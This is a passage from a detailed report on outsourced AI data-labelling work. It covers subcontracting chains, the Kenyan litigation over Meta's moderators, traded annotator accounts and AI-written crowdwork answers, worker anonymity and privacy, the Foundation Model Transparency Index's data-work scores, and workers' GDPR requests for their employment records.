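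How workers were recruited is less clear. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, joined the subcontracting chain in 2024 after a recruiter messaged her on LinkedIn about a job as a "writing analyst", according to the investigation that Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. In June 2024 The Christian Science Monitor reported that workers felt misled by recruiters at some 90 third-party contractors, many of which competed for GlobalLogic's business.

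That number is hard to reconcile with the estimate in The Nation (2025) that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to 10 contractors. One figure probably covers the companies that Google pays and the other the recruiters below them. Outsiders can't check, because the number of people working on Google's projects isn't public and GlobalLogic declined to comment.

Raters may also not know what their ratings are for. WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* describes people who evaluate, edit and rewrite Gemini's answers. According to Slashdot's summary, internal documents that WIRED saw suggest that GlobalLogic was also using the ratings to train an AI system to rate answers by itself. If so, the raters' judgement could keep shaping Gemini after they left. An auditor who asked who rated a later version might learn that an AI system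 did, and would have to search GlobalLogic's records to find the people whose ratings trained it.

GlobalLogic's records wouldn't cover the model's whole history either. Workers at Appen helped train Google's AI until Google ended that contract in 2024 and moved the work to what it called "new suppliers". Appen, which had earned about 30% of its revenue from Google, cut at least 100 direct employees. Silva couldn't establish how many independent contributors lost work. When a developer changes vendors, the old vendor keeps the earlier part of the record but no longer has a client who might ask for it.

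### What SOMO could map from outside

SOMO's mapping shows how much an outsider can learn from public sources. Silva also wrote to the five technology companies and two of their suppliers before publishing. The resulting list has 30 intermediaries, 20 of them headquartered in the United States. Silva calls the list "likely incomplete", and a commercial database includes almost 500 companies in the business.

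Amazon appears to have 18 suppliers, and Google and Microsoft appear to have 15 each. These add up to 48, so many of the 30 suppliers must serve more than one of these companies. A worker who knows the supplier therefore can't infer the client.

Some connections remain unconfirmed. Scale AI answered SOMO's other questions but did not confirm that it works for Amazon. Amazon, Google and Meta declined in 2025 to name their annotation services. The developers also rarely disclose which work they do in-house. The location of a supplier's headquarters doesn't reliably show where people do the work, and knowing that a client uses a supplier doesn't show which model the data went into.

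Trade names add to the confusion. Privacy International's *Data labellers build AI in secret* notes that Remotasks is a subsidiary of Scale AI, and Dzieza identifies Data Annotation Tech as Surge AI's platform. Someone may work on either platform for years without ever dealing with the parent company under its own name. Press reports sometimes count one business twice by listing Surge AI and DataAnnotation as separate vendors.

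### Meta, Sama and Majorel in Kenya

The best-documented chain runs through Nairobi, where Sama employed people to moderate Facebook for Meta. Content moderation isn't always data work, but Sama's workers there also label visual data for Meta, including footage from its smart glasses, according to Digital Watch's *Human workers behind AI training raise new privacy concerns*.

Sama announced redundancies in January 2023 and stopped moderating content that March. Meta had hired another outsourcing firm, Majorel (now Teleperformance), to take over. About 185 of Sama's moderators sued, and The Standard's *Court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings* reports their allegation that a blacklist kept them out of the same jobs at Majorel. Majorel told the court that it alone decided whom to hire. Testing the allegation would require correspondence from Sama, Meta and Majorel.

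It isn't even certain which Sama company holds which records. The two Sama NDAs that Tighanimine and colleagues obtained came from differently named legal entities, although both workers were at the same location. The Kenyan court judgments and the employment papers they quote add three more versions of the name, Samasource EPZ Limited, Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited and Samasource EPZ Kenya Ltd. Some of these are probably clerical errors, but an auditor would have to find out which, because a demand for records has to go to the company that holds them.

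Majorel's records also have gaps. A Kenyan content moderator there had a contract for a "Swahili customer representative grade A" and was told at hiring that the job was only translation. A search of personnel files for content moderators would miss this person. Another worker, one of five whom Tighanimine and colleagues helped request their files, received no contract.

The company told one of the five that it keeps employment data for five years after a person leaves, as Kenyan law requires. It told another that it deletes training records, performance reviews and attendance logs after 12 or 20 months. Two years after a moderator left, an auditor could therefore confirm that the person had worked there but might find no training records and no attendance log to compare with the pay.

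### What Kenyan courts have decided about Meta

In June 2023 a judge of Kenya's labour court found that Meta was the moderators' "primary or principal" employer and that Sama was merely its agent. The judge made this finding before the trial, in ruling on a request for temporary protection against the redundancies. The Court of Appeal later quoted the ruling at length in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), published by Kenya Law.

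According to the judge, Meta owned the work and the digital workspace, set the policies, monitored performance through software and calculated the pay. Sama recruited and trained people and provided an office. But the judge complained of "little, no or scanty evidence" from the companies about their relationship. They had produced no outsourcing contract, and one set of terms offered to a moderator didn't identify the employer. Sama mentioned a contractor between Meta and itself, but the contractor remained anonymous.

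Keeping the contract out of court didn't help Meta at this stage. Without a document dividing the duties between the companies, the judge inferred from their conduct that the duties were Meta's.

In its *Samasource* judgment of September 20, 2024, the Court of Appeal wrote that the labour court had decided questions that belonged to a full hearing, where lawyers can cross-examine witnesses. One of its main examples was the labour court's finding that Meta was the principal employer.

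On the same day, the court dismissed Meta's appeals to be removed from the litigation entirely. In Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), Meta argued that it was a foreign company that did no business in Kenya, and that it had no part in employment contracts for which Sama accepted full responsibility. The moderators' lawyer cited a 2005 Kenyan decision which, on the lawyer's reading, makes whoever assigns and supervises outsourced work liable when that work harms people. The judges held that whether Meta employed the moderators was a question of fact, and left Meta's role to be decided at trial.

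Kenyan courts have allowed the moderators to sue the client company but have not made a final ruling on whether it is responsible. The 185 moderators are seeking $1.6bn, according to the Associated Press's *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023, and a 2026 overview by the legal website Conflict of Laws describes the litigation as still under way. A trial may reveal the missing contract, and would probably also show who set the moderators' instructions, since control over the work is part of the evidence about who employed them.

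### Why the chains exist

Critics think companies build these chains to avoid responsibility. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Indian research group Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, refers to "subcontracting structures designed to externalise risk". Meta's defence in Kenya fits that description, and Silva notes that Google has also pointed to its vendors when workers went to court. Critics can also point to Amazon, which screens the data-work vendors on its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity and checks that their employees sign NDAs. Silva found no sign that it screens for labour conditions.

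None of this shows why the companies set up the chains. A company that had outsourced for ordinary reasons would probably raise the same defence if sued. GIZ's report draws on desk research and consultations with workers, organisers and researchers, who can describe the effects of subcontracting much better than they can describe why companies chose it.

Companies also have good ordinary reasons to outsource. Dzieza describes a typical cycle in which a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists. They work until there is enough data for a batch, and then everyone waits while the developer tests its effect. The next order may be only for organic chemists, or for biologists, or it may never come. Few developers would want to hire permanent staff for such irregular work. Companies also need workers who speak particular languages, and Sama brought moderators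 to Nairobi from several African countries. Tighanimine and colleagues, who are critical of the outsourcing firms, cite earlier fieldwork in Kenya and Uganda that found companies choose between in-house work and outsourcing based on volume, confidentiality and the skills required.

These reasons explain why a developer uses a vendor and why the vendor uses a recruiter, but they are much worse at explaining why the records aren't passed along with the data. A developer that needs organic chemists for three weeks can still ask for proof of their degrees and a sample of the payroll. Fear of competitors may justify hiding the developer's name from workers, but it can't justify leaving the developer unaware of what they are paid. Some of this ignorance is at least convenient for the developer. It may also be lack of interest, because a developer that wants better chemistry answers may never have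 thought to ask about wages.

Katya's first project would have left its guidelines and staff list scattered in the same places whether the client was avoiding responsibility or simply had enough data. The client's motive matters more for the remedy. If developers have just never asked for these records, a standard contract clause would fix much of the problem cheaply. A developer that wants to avoid responsibility won't write that clause, because proof that it knew about underpayment would weaken its defence in court. It would keep the records only if something like a supply-chain due diligence law required it to.

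## What anonymous work hides and whom it protects

Even if every company in a subcontracting chain kept its lookup table, the tables would identify only an account, and the person who opened the account may not be the one doing the work. The word "anonymous" is also ambiguous unless it is clear who cannot identify whom, because a worker can be anonymous to the public while the vendor holds a scan of their passport.

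| Who can't identify whom | Usual reason | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public can't identify the worker | Developers rarely publish names | Who made the judgements |
| The developer can't identify the worker | The vendor sends only codes | Whether one person worked under several codes or vendors |
| The vendor can't identify the worker | Somebody else is using the account | Who is working, from where and with what skills |
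| The auditor can't identify the worker | The auditor has the developer's files but not the vendor's | Whether qualifications are real, and whom to interview |
| The worker can't identify the client | Projects have codenames | What the work is for |

Data work is usually pseudonymous rather than fully anonymous. A pseudonym is a stable identifier, such as "worker 4817", that links everything an account has done without naming the worker. Without pseudonyms, nobody could tell whether 1,000 judgements came from 1,000 people or one.

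Workers can't decide whether they want to help a client they can't identify. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive* describes how gig workers in Africa unknowingly aided the US military through the vendor Appen, one of the suppliers to a secret unit called Big Safari. Workers in East Africa and South Asia unknowingly built AI systems for suppressing dissent in Russia, according to a 2024 investigation summarised in GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South*. Telling workers who the client is wouldn't expose any of them, so concern for their safety doesn't justify hiding it from them.

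### What an identity check establishes

To join Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers, a worker gives a name, address and phone number, confirms the number, supplies identity and tax details and connects a payment account. The worker's Outlier account is then "ready to task", according to AlgorithmWatch's undercover investigation, *Scams and Shadow Workers*. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, an identity-checking company, according to Reuters, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). Mercor requires a background check, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of Dzieza's feature on the company's workers.

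Amazon does little to screen Mechanical Turk workers. As *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* explains, clients judge an account mainly by how often earlier clients rejected its work. But academic researchers are expected to pay everyone who finishes a study, even if the answers are poor, so a bot or a careless worker can have almost no rejections.

At best, an identity check at sign-up shows that a real person with a real document opened the account, but not who is answering questions three months later.

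### Rented accounts and unproven expertise

Outlier pays different rates in different countries, which makes an account from a rich country valuable to someone in a poor one. AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as a Spanish resident in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. "Felix", a man with a Kenyan phone number who claimed to get ten accounts a day ready for work, began opening an Outlier account with the resident's details. Platforms can recognise and block commercial VPNs, so he used a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID, so their test doesn't show whether the account would have passed.

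The reporters also tried to buy an account. They paid $70, then another $30 for a supposed "fraud extension", and received only a demand for $50 more. Some sellers are evidently swindling buyers, so the number of adverts overstates the trade. According to Briefly's *AI training is booming*, Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. There doesn't seem to be a public estimate of how much training data comes from traded accounts.

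When AlgorithmWatch advertised for people to work on an account for 40% of its earnings, six Kenyans discussed the offer. One said that a Canadian account owner already gave him half. A worker who got 40% of an account earning $35 an hour would make $14 an hour. The vendor's payroll would list a European or Canadian earning $35, and that person could produce a genuine passport. An auditor who relied on these records would therefore confirm the wrong country and the wrong wage.

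Traded accounts also undermine worker codes. Another Kenyan said he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If they had stayed open, a developer would have seen 40 codes and might have taken them for 40 independent people. Nvidia's method of having three to five people judge each item depends on that independence, because when three accounts judge an item, one person using two of them decides the majority vote.

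AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier didn't answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany had noticed many more bans, so the company seems to catch some people working on accounts that aren't theirs.

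Credentials can be unreliable even when nobody has traded the account. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people and AI models can tell a singular "they" from a plural one. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students were right 80.8% of the time, more often than the crowdworkers who had described themselves as experts in English. Those self-descriptions were a poor guide to quality, but the result doesn't prove that anybody lied, because an inattentive expert would also do badly.

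### How often workers submit AI-written answers

Vendors sell human judgement, so they forbid workers to use AI. Most measurements of how often people use it anyway come from academic surveys. The participants are on crowdsourcing platforms but aren't labelling data for a commercial developer.

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and 49 on Mechanical Turk. All participants lived in the United States and had approval rates above 98%. The software logged keystrokes, copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, where requiring a high approval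 rate evidently did very little to screen out such participants.

The 8% is four people, so the true rate on Prolific could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm that AI had written a flagged answer. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that a few people ran many accounts.

*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for Prolific, which advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants". In the pilot study, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. This is closer to an upper limit on AI use, because people also copy text to look up a word. But some answers contained phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Rilla and colleagues distinguish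 people who use AI to help with an answer from those who hand the entire study to an AI agent. Xu and Malkin saw no agents in their 2025 data, but agents have since become much easier to use.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (October 2026) had better evidence because it drew on workers' ChatGPT histories. It matched Prolific submissions to ChatGPT exchanges from the same period and used a classifier to identify those in which the worker was getting help. It found that 68.4% of workers had gotten such help at least once, but few did so for a substantial share of their submissions. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker had only one exchange with ChatGPT. The histories wouldn't show help from other chatbots, so the true figures may be higher. Researchers had paid for virtually all of the assisted submissions.

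Researchers can't reliably detect AI-written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had used crowdsourcing to collect written answers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and 28 of the 44 treated unusually fast work as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Six of the 44 researchers kept the suspect answers in their data without special treatment.

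The evidence on commercial data work is anecdotal. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors on OpenAI projects. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using AI. Reviewers checking for AI use are told that detection software is unreliable and that they must not run it. They have to judge the overall pattern of someone's work, and they are not allowed to tell a worker what made them suspicious. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

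AI use can change the opinions in the data as well as the style. In the drone survey, 29.6% of the answers that seemed human included a request that operators delete people's data, compared with 11.1% of the suspected AI answers. A developer that trained on the suspected AI answers would underestimate how much people care about deletion.

Preference data may be even harder to check, because a worker who asks a chatbot which answer is better only has to click on that answer, without pasting any text. Some bad judgements don't involve AI. One contractor told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. An identity check wouldn't catch this person, but comparing their choices with other people's might.

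### What anonymity protects workers from

Workers have good reasons to want anonymity. According to 凤凰网, most of those in Dzieza's feature asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Cox's sources had no permission to speak to the press. *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited*, a student policy report by Ankers Brailsford, describes blacklisting within and between platforms and says the threat discourages complaints. A public list of names would make blacklists easier to compile.

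Publishing workers' names could also expose them to harassment or political pressure. Someone who judged answers about abortion or Taiwan might face abuse from strangers, or questions from their own government. Workers who expected this might choose the safest answer instead of the one they thought best, so naming them could make the data worse. Developers publish so few names that it is hard to say how often any of this would happen. OpenAI thanked labellers by name in the InstructGPT paper, but most of the danger comes from linking a name to a particular judgement, which readers of the paper can't do.

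European data-protection law treats identifiability in a similar way. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are pseudonymous if nobody can attribute them to a person without extra information, which the holder must keep separately. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that such data can be personal for the organisation that holds the extra information but not for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. A file of coded judgements might therefore count as personal data at the vendor but not at the developer. The GDPR also gives political opinions special protection, which could cover judgements on contested questions. A vendor could still show names to an auditor, but it would need a legal basis and should disclose no more than the audit requires.

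Workers whom the public can't identify may still have very little privacy from the vendor. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), the privacy group noyb announces five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to Bot Mutiny, they allege that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of an entire session. The complaints also object to repeated, unexplained identity checks. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), Scale AI replied that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them.

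These complaints are hard to resolve because keystroke logs are some of the best evidence that a person wrote an answer. Xu and Malkin recommend that researchers collect them. If a vendor stopped collecting them, its workers would have more privacy, but an auditor would find it harder to check that a person did the work. A vendor could compromise by logging only paste events, or by deleting the logs once it has checked the work.

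Workers themselves can have trouble accessing these records. The complaints also allege that Scale AI did not answer data requests. Oyange, a former TikTok moderator and data labeller, began studying privacy law after seeing how hard it was for workers to get their own information.

### Two hundred workers in forty cells

Workers' backgrounds can affect their ratings, so outsiders have a legitimate interest in who supplied the judgements. The usual compromise is to publish group totals. Suppose a vendor used 200 workers from five countries, four professions and two genders. A full table would have 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 cells, with an average of five people in each. Publishing a cell with only one female nurse in Ghana would practically identify her, so the vendor hides every cell with fewer than 10 people.

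Most of the table then disappears. At most 20 cells could contain 10 people, because that would use up all 200 workers. If the workers were spread across the cells at random, only about one cell would reach 10. Coarser tables do much better:

| Breakdown | Cells | Average workers per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 5 | 40 |
| Country and gender | 10 | 20 |
| Country and profession | 20 | 10 |
| Country, profession and gender | 40 | 5 |

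Reporting by country alone would probably leave every cell visible. An auditor could use the table to check a claim that the workforce came from five countries, or to see that 120 of the 200 people were in one of them. But separate totals don't show how characteristics combine. If the vendor reports 40 Kenyans in one table and 50 doctors in another, the number of Kenyan doctors could be anything from 0 to 40.

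Large cells can also reveal individual workers' answers. Suppose the vendor reports that 22 of 40 workers in Kenya preferred an answer criticising the government, and a month later that 21 of 39 did. If the only change was that one worker left, anyone who knows who left can tell that this person preferred the critical answer. And if all 40 had chosen the same answer, a single table would reveal every worker's opinion.

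The rule about small cells matters for publication, but an auditor bound by confidentiality could see all 40 cells and the coded judgements behind them. If each account belonged to one person and the recorded backgrounds were right, the auditor could then measure disagreement between groups or find out whether a few accounts did most of the work.

Checking that proviso requires a confidential link between the code and the person, as does checking a medical licence, finding out what a worker actually received, or paying a worker overdue wages. The vendor or an independent register could hold the link, and the public would not need to see it.

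The auditor wouldn't need all 200 names. If someone other than the registered worker were using 40 of the accounts, a random sample of 20 would have only about a 1% chance of missing all of them. Inspecting passports wouldn't be enough, because the owner of a rented account has a genuine one. A better test would be to call the 20 people and ask each to explain some recent judgements and complete a similar task during the call.

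## What companies publish and what outsiders have found out

An auditor usually needs a vendor's cooperation to phone a sample of its workers. Without that cooperation, outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish and on surveys, leaks, lawsuits and requests for personal data.

### Three questions in the Transparency Index

The most systematic record of what developers publish is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, released in December 2025. Its researchers, mostly from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two people scored each of the 1,300 items independently and agreed on 89.4% of them, and the team settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company could then dispute its scores.

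Three of the indicators concern data work. To earn the points, a company must disclose:

- the five largest sources of new human-generated data for its flagship model, such as the names of its vendors;
- the instructions it gave each of those sources;
- what the workers at those sources are paid, which countries at least a quarter of them work in, and what labour protections they have.

The indicators require little disclosure. The sample answer for the third is two sentences long and describes an imaginary company with an in-house team paid $20 an hour and a vendor whose workers in Kenya earn 15,000 shillings a month. Even full marks would leave gaps. If a vendor manages the workers, the second indicator covers only what the developer told the vendor, so it would miss rules the vendor added, such as Surge AI's list of approved websites. The researchers also score companies' statements without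 checking them against payslips.

The three indicators belong to a group of 12 on how companies acquire data, and the average score for the group was 31%. A range in the last column shows the values consistent with the group score.

| Company | Data acquisition score | Points on the three data-work indicators |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% (12 of 12) | 3 |
| AI21 Labs | 92% (11) | 2 or 3 |
| Writer | 58% (7) | 0 to 3 |
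| Google, Meta | 33% (4) | 0 to 3 |
| Anthropic | 25% (3) | 0 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 17% (2) | 0 to 2 |
| OpenAI | 8% (1) | 0 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0 |

At least five of the 13 companies therefore published nothing about data work that earned a point. A poor search probably doesn't explain this. Six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, sent no report, so the researchers searched for the information themselves and had an AI agent search separately. The agent found a lot that the researchers had missed about how companies distribute and monitor their models. It found much less about what goes into the models, including data work, adding something for at most one indicator per company.

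Companies are also cooperating less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre that helped create the index, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, even though Nvidia had named the vendors behind its public preference dataset. The average score fell from 58 to 41, but the researchers had made the test harder and kept only nine indicators unchanged, so the fall overstates how much less transparent companies have become.

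In July 2026 the index's website still showed the December 2025 edition as the latest. The scores describe models such as Claude 4, o3 and Grok 3, which their developers have since replaced.

### How IBM got full marks

IBM earned all three data-work points by saying that it acquired no new human-generated data. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* marks the questions about instructions and labour as "not applicable" and gives full credit for both. That is fair, since "none" is a complete answer, but IBM's perfect score on data work contains no information about any data worker.

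A company can truthfully report no new human data while its model learns from judgements that people made for another developer. Under the index's rules, preference data that somebody else has already published counts as a public dataset. IBM also generated training data with other companies' models, including Mixtral and Phi-3.5, and those companies may have used human raters. IBM says it licenses data from four organisations, one of which it calls "Scale", presumably Scale AI, but it doesn't describe what it bought.

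This weakens one of the index's main arguments, that secrecy is largely a company's own choice. The researchers base that conclusion on scores for the ingredients of models, which range from zero to full marks. The argument is persuasive for computing power, which every developer uses and two companies disclosed fully. But IBM's score doesn't show that a company with thousands of raters could be equally open about them.

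IBM gave the audit firm Schellman direct access to its training data while Schellman was certifying that IBM met ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. So at least one large developer has shown its data to an outside auditor without publishing it.

### Points for secrecy and for not knowing

The researchers also generally award a point to a company that says clearly that a contract forbids disclosure. Neither IBM nor Anthropic revealed how it pays its data suppliers, for example, but IBM got the point because it said that its contract with the supplier Webhose prevented it from doing so. Anthropic declined to answer because the information was proprietary, and got no point. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* explains that the company hadn't cited a specific contract.

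The researchers adopted this rule partly because a developer may not have the information or may not be free to share it. Outsiders can at least learn from IBM's answer that a contract exists and whom else they could ask. But companies negotiate their own contracts, so a developer could earn the point by agreeing to a secrecy clause that it wanted anyway.

A developer also gets the point for data workers' pay, location and protections if it says that it doesn't know their conditions. Anthropic scored zero on this indicator despite publishing more than that. Its standard supplier contract requires vendors of crowd work to meet minimum wellbeing standards and to "consider" a further set of best practices. The scorers acknowledged this but found nothing about pay. The companies' answers are much more informative than the scores, because a point for labour practices can mean that a company disclosed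 its workers' pay, that it has no such workers or that it has never found out their conditions.

### What system cards mention

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's training and safety tests. The card for Claude 4, which Stanford CRFM quotes, lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the model's sources of data. It says that workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave, and that Anthropic works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay. Anthropic told the index that it uses in-house teams and a variety of vendors, but it didn't name the vendors. It had described its instructions to workers in older research papers, but the scorers gave no credit for those because it was unclear whether the instructions were still in use.

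OpenAI's card for o3 is briefer and lists information from "human trainers" among the data sources. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records no information on the three data-work indicators. Google said in its response to the index that its later training stages included "human preference" data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. The report quotes no vendor's name in that answer, but SOMO, working from outside the company, linked Google to 15 vendors.

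OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* is no more specific. It lists "human-generated text" as part of the model's training data. The document lists publicly available data separately, so OpenAI probably means text that it commissioned or that its users wrote. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the text data in exactly the same words, so readers couldn't tell from these descriptions if OpenAI had replaced all its data workers between the two models.

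### What American data workers reported

Surveys can collect facts that companies don't publish and may not record. Researchers for a survey by Communications Workers of America and TechEquity tested their questions on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks. They collected responses and held interviews between April and July 2025. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

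Of the respondents, 26% spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour, or $435. Someone who also waited eight hours without pay would really earn $435 / 37 = $11.76 an hour, though the vendor's payroll would still show $15.

Many of the surveyed workers have a target time for each task, and more than half of those who do said that it was often too short to do the task accurately. An auditor couldn't learn this from the finished labels alone, although it might help explain errors in them.

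The survey's weakness is that respondents chose to take part, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer a union's survey. A random sample of 160 would give the 87% figure for inadequate training a margin of error of about five percentage points, but nobody can calculate one for a self-selected sample. The report also has some inconsistencies, such as putting the share of independent contractors at 23% in one place and 19% in another. These don't change the overall findings, but they make precise comparisons unwise.

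Recruiting people on the platforms can avoid some of this bias. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a European study in which the researcher Ter Hoeven and her team posted a short survey as a task on several platforms and received more than 5,000 responses. That method reaches people who have never heard of a union. But it misses the employees of outsourcing firms, who don't look for tasks on those platforms. A person with several accounts could also answer more than once.

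Interviews can describe a problem in detail but leave out the company's name, the fact that an auditor needs most. In October 2025 the news agency AFP published Rojas's investigation, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*. In it, Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who works for five labelling platforms from Colombia, said that one employer had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work after updating its payroll software. She couldn't name the company because she had signed an NDA, so an inspector who read the article would not have known where to go.

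### Leaked documents and data breaches

A leaked document shows exactly what workers were asked to do, which few of them could reproduce from memory. Journalists can check whether it is genuine by interviewing workers, as Business Insider did with xAI's documents. A company's reply can also help, as when Anthropic effectively confirmed that the list of approved websites was real by attributing it to Surge AI.

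Even a genuine guideline may not have affected a model, and leaks are a biased sample. People tend to leak instructions that shock them, and newspapers tend to print those that will interest readers. Few people would risk a lawsuit to reveal routine instructions about comments in computer code, so the guidelines that reach the public are probably more political than average. Small vendors and less widely spoken languages probably get little attention for similar reasons.

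Accidental exposure has less of this bias because nobody picks the documents for their content. Scale AI, for example, left client material in public Google Docs. A journalist would still have chosen what to report, but anyone who found the documents could see that they came from the company's own files.

Data from breaches is harder to use. A stolen vendor database might contain the pay records and lookup tables that an audit needs, along with the passports and home addresses of thousands of workers. The thieves could have altered it, and a researcher who downloaded it might be breaking the law. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after such a breach, so vendors have a strong reason to restrict access to their records further. The most defensible use of a breach is probably to learn that a type of record exists and then ask the company for the original.

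### What lawsuits can force into the open

Court papers often contain details of the work that no system card mentions. Rojas saw documents from several US cases in which workers accuse Scale AI of not paying them, wrongly treating them as contractors or exposing them to traumatic material without adequate safeguards. The workers said they had to talk to a chatbot about subjects such as how to commit suicide or poison someone.

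These are allegations. Scale AI declined to discuss the cases but acknowledged that some of its work involves sensitive content. It said it always warns workers beforehand, lets them stop a task at any time and offers mental-health resources. The two sides seem to agree that people do this work but disagree about the safeguards.

A trial is the most powerful of these methods because a court can order a company to hand over records and can question its managers under oath. But many cases settle or go to private arbitration before that happens. In Kenya, the companies had not produced an outsourcing contract when a judge first ruled on Meta's role. The public also learns more from lawsuits about pay and injuries than about guidelines, because a worker whose only complaint is that the instructions are slanted usually has no legal claim.

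Many disputes never reach a court. Kenyan labellers say Remotasks cut off their accounts in March 2024 without paying what it owed them. Its parent company says it closed accounts for breaking the rules and paid for all completed tasks. A court could demand the account logs and payment records, which could settle much of this dispute. In October 2025, Kenya's Data Labelers Association was still considering whether to sue.

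### Five requests under European data law

Workers can sometimes demand records without suing. Under the GDPR, a person may ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The organisation must reply within a month, or within three if the request is complex. The person can also ask for some of the data in machine-readable form, a right known as data portability. Tighanimine and colleagues tested whether content moderators in Africa could use these rights to get their employment papers from two outsourcing firms. The researchers believe nobody had tried this with such a firm before.

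The firms were Teleperformance, headquartered in Paris, and Sama, based in San Francisco with offices in the Netherlands. Both at first refused, saying that Kenyan law applied. The researchers argue that the GDPR covers any organisation that moves personal data into or out of the EU. The regulation is narrower than that. For a company with an office in the EU, the use of the data must be connected with that office's activities. This is probably easier to show for a French group than for an American company with a Dutch office. Both firms sent some files once the workers insisted, but that doesn't settle the legal question, because a company may find it easier to send files than to argue.

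Three of the five workers had been at Teleperformance in Kenya. The other two had been at Sama. The paper lists those two under Nigeria, although their NDAs name Kenyan companies and they were paid in Kenyan shillings. All five had already spoken publicly about their jobs.

The process ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The workers first read the firms' privacy policies and found out where to send a request. Each then listed the data they remembered their employer collecting, so they would notice if anything was missing. With help from PersonalData.IO, a Swiss data-rights organisation, they asked whether the firm held data about them. Once the firm confirmed that it did, they sent a longer request for particular kinds of record. If the firm withheld something, they followed up as many as three times.

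Sama let workers request their data by emailing its data protection officer. Teleperformance made them use an online form, which couldn't handle a request for a copy and a request for portable data at the same time. The company replied from a no-reply address, and it sent one worker a broken link to a different form. For payslips, it directed all three workers to a staff website. Two of them had lost their login details when they left the company, and the third could log in but couldn't download anything.

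| Worker | Firm | Contract | NDA | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teleperformance | Appointment letter only | None | The first reply held no personal data, only a general policy on keeping records |
| 2 | Teleperformance | None | None | Almost everything; the firm sent the same policy and a data collection form |
| 3 | Teleperformance | Contract and offer letter | None | Downloadable payslips |
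| 4 | Sama | Contract and offer letter | Yes, at first without one page | All payslips; a performance rating that someone had deleted |
| 5 | Sama | Contract | Yes | Much of the personal and background-check material that worker 4 received |

The five workers recovered three contracts, one appointment letter and two NDAs in total. Only worker 4 got more after further pressure on the firms.

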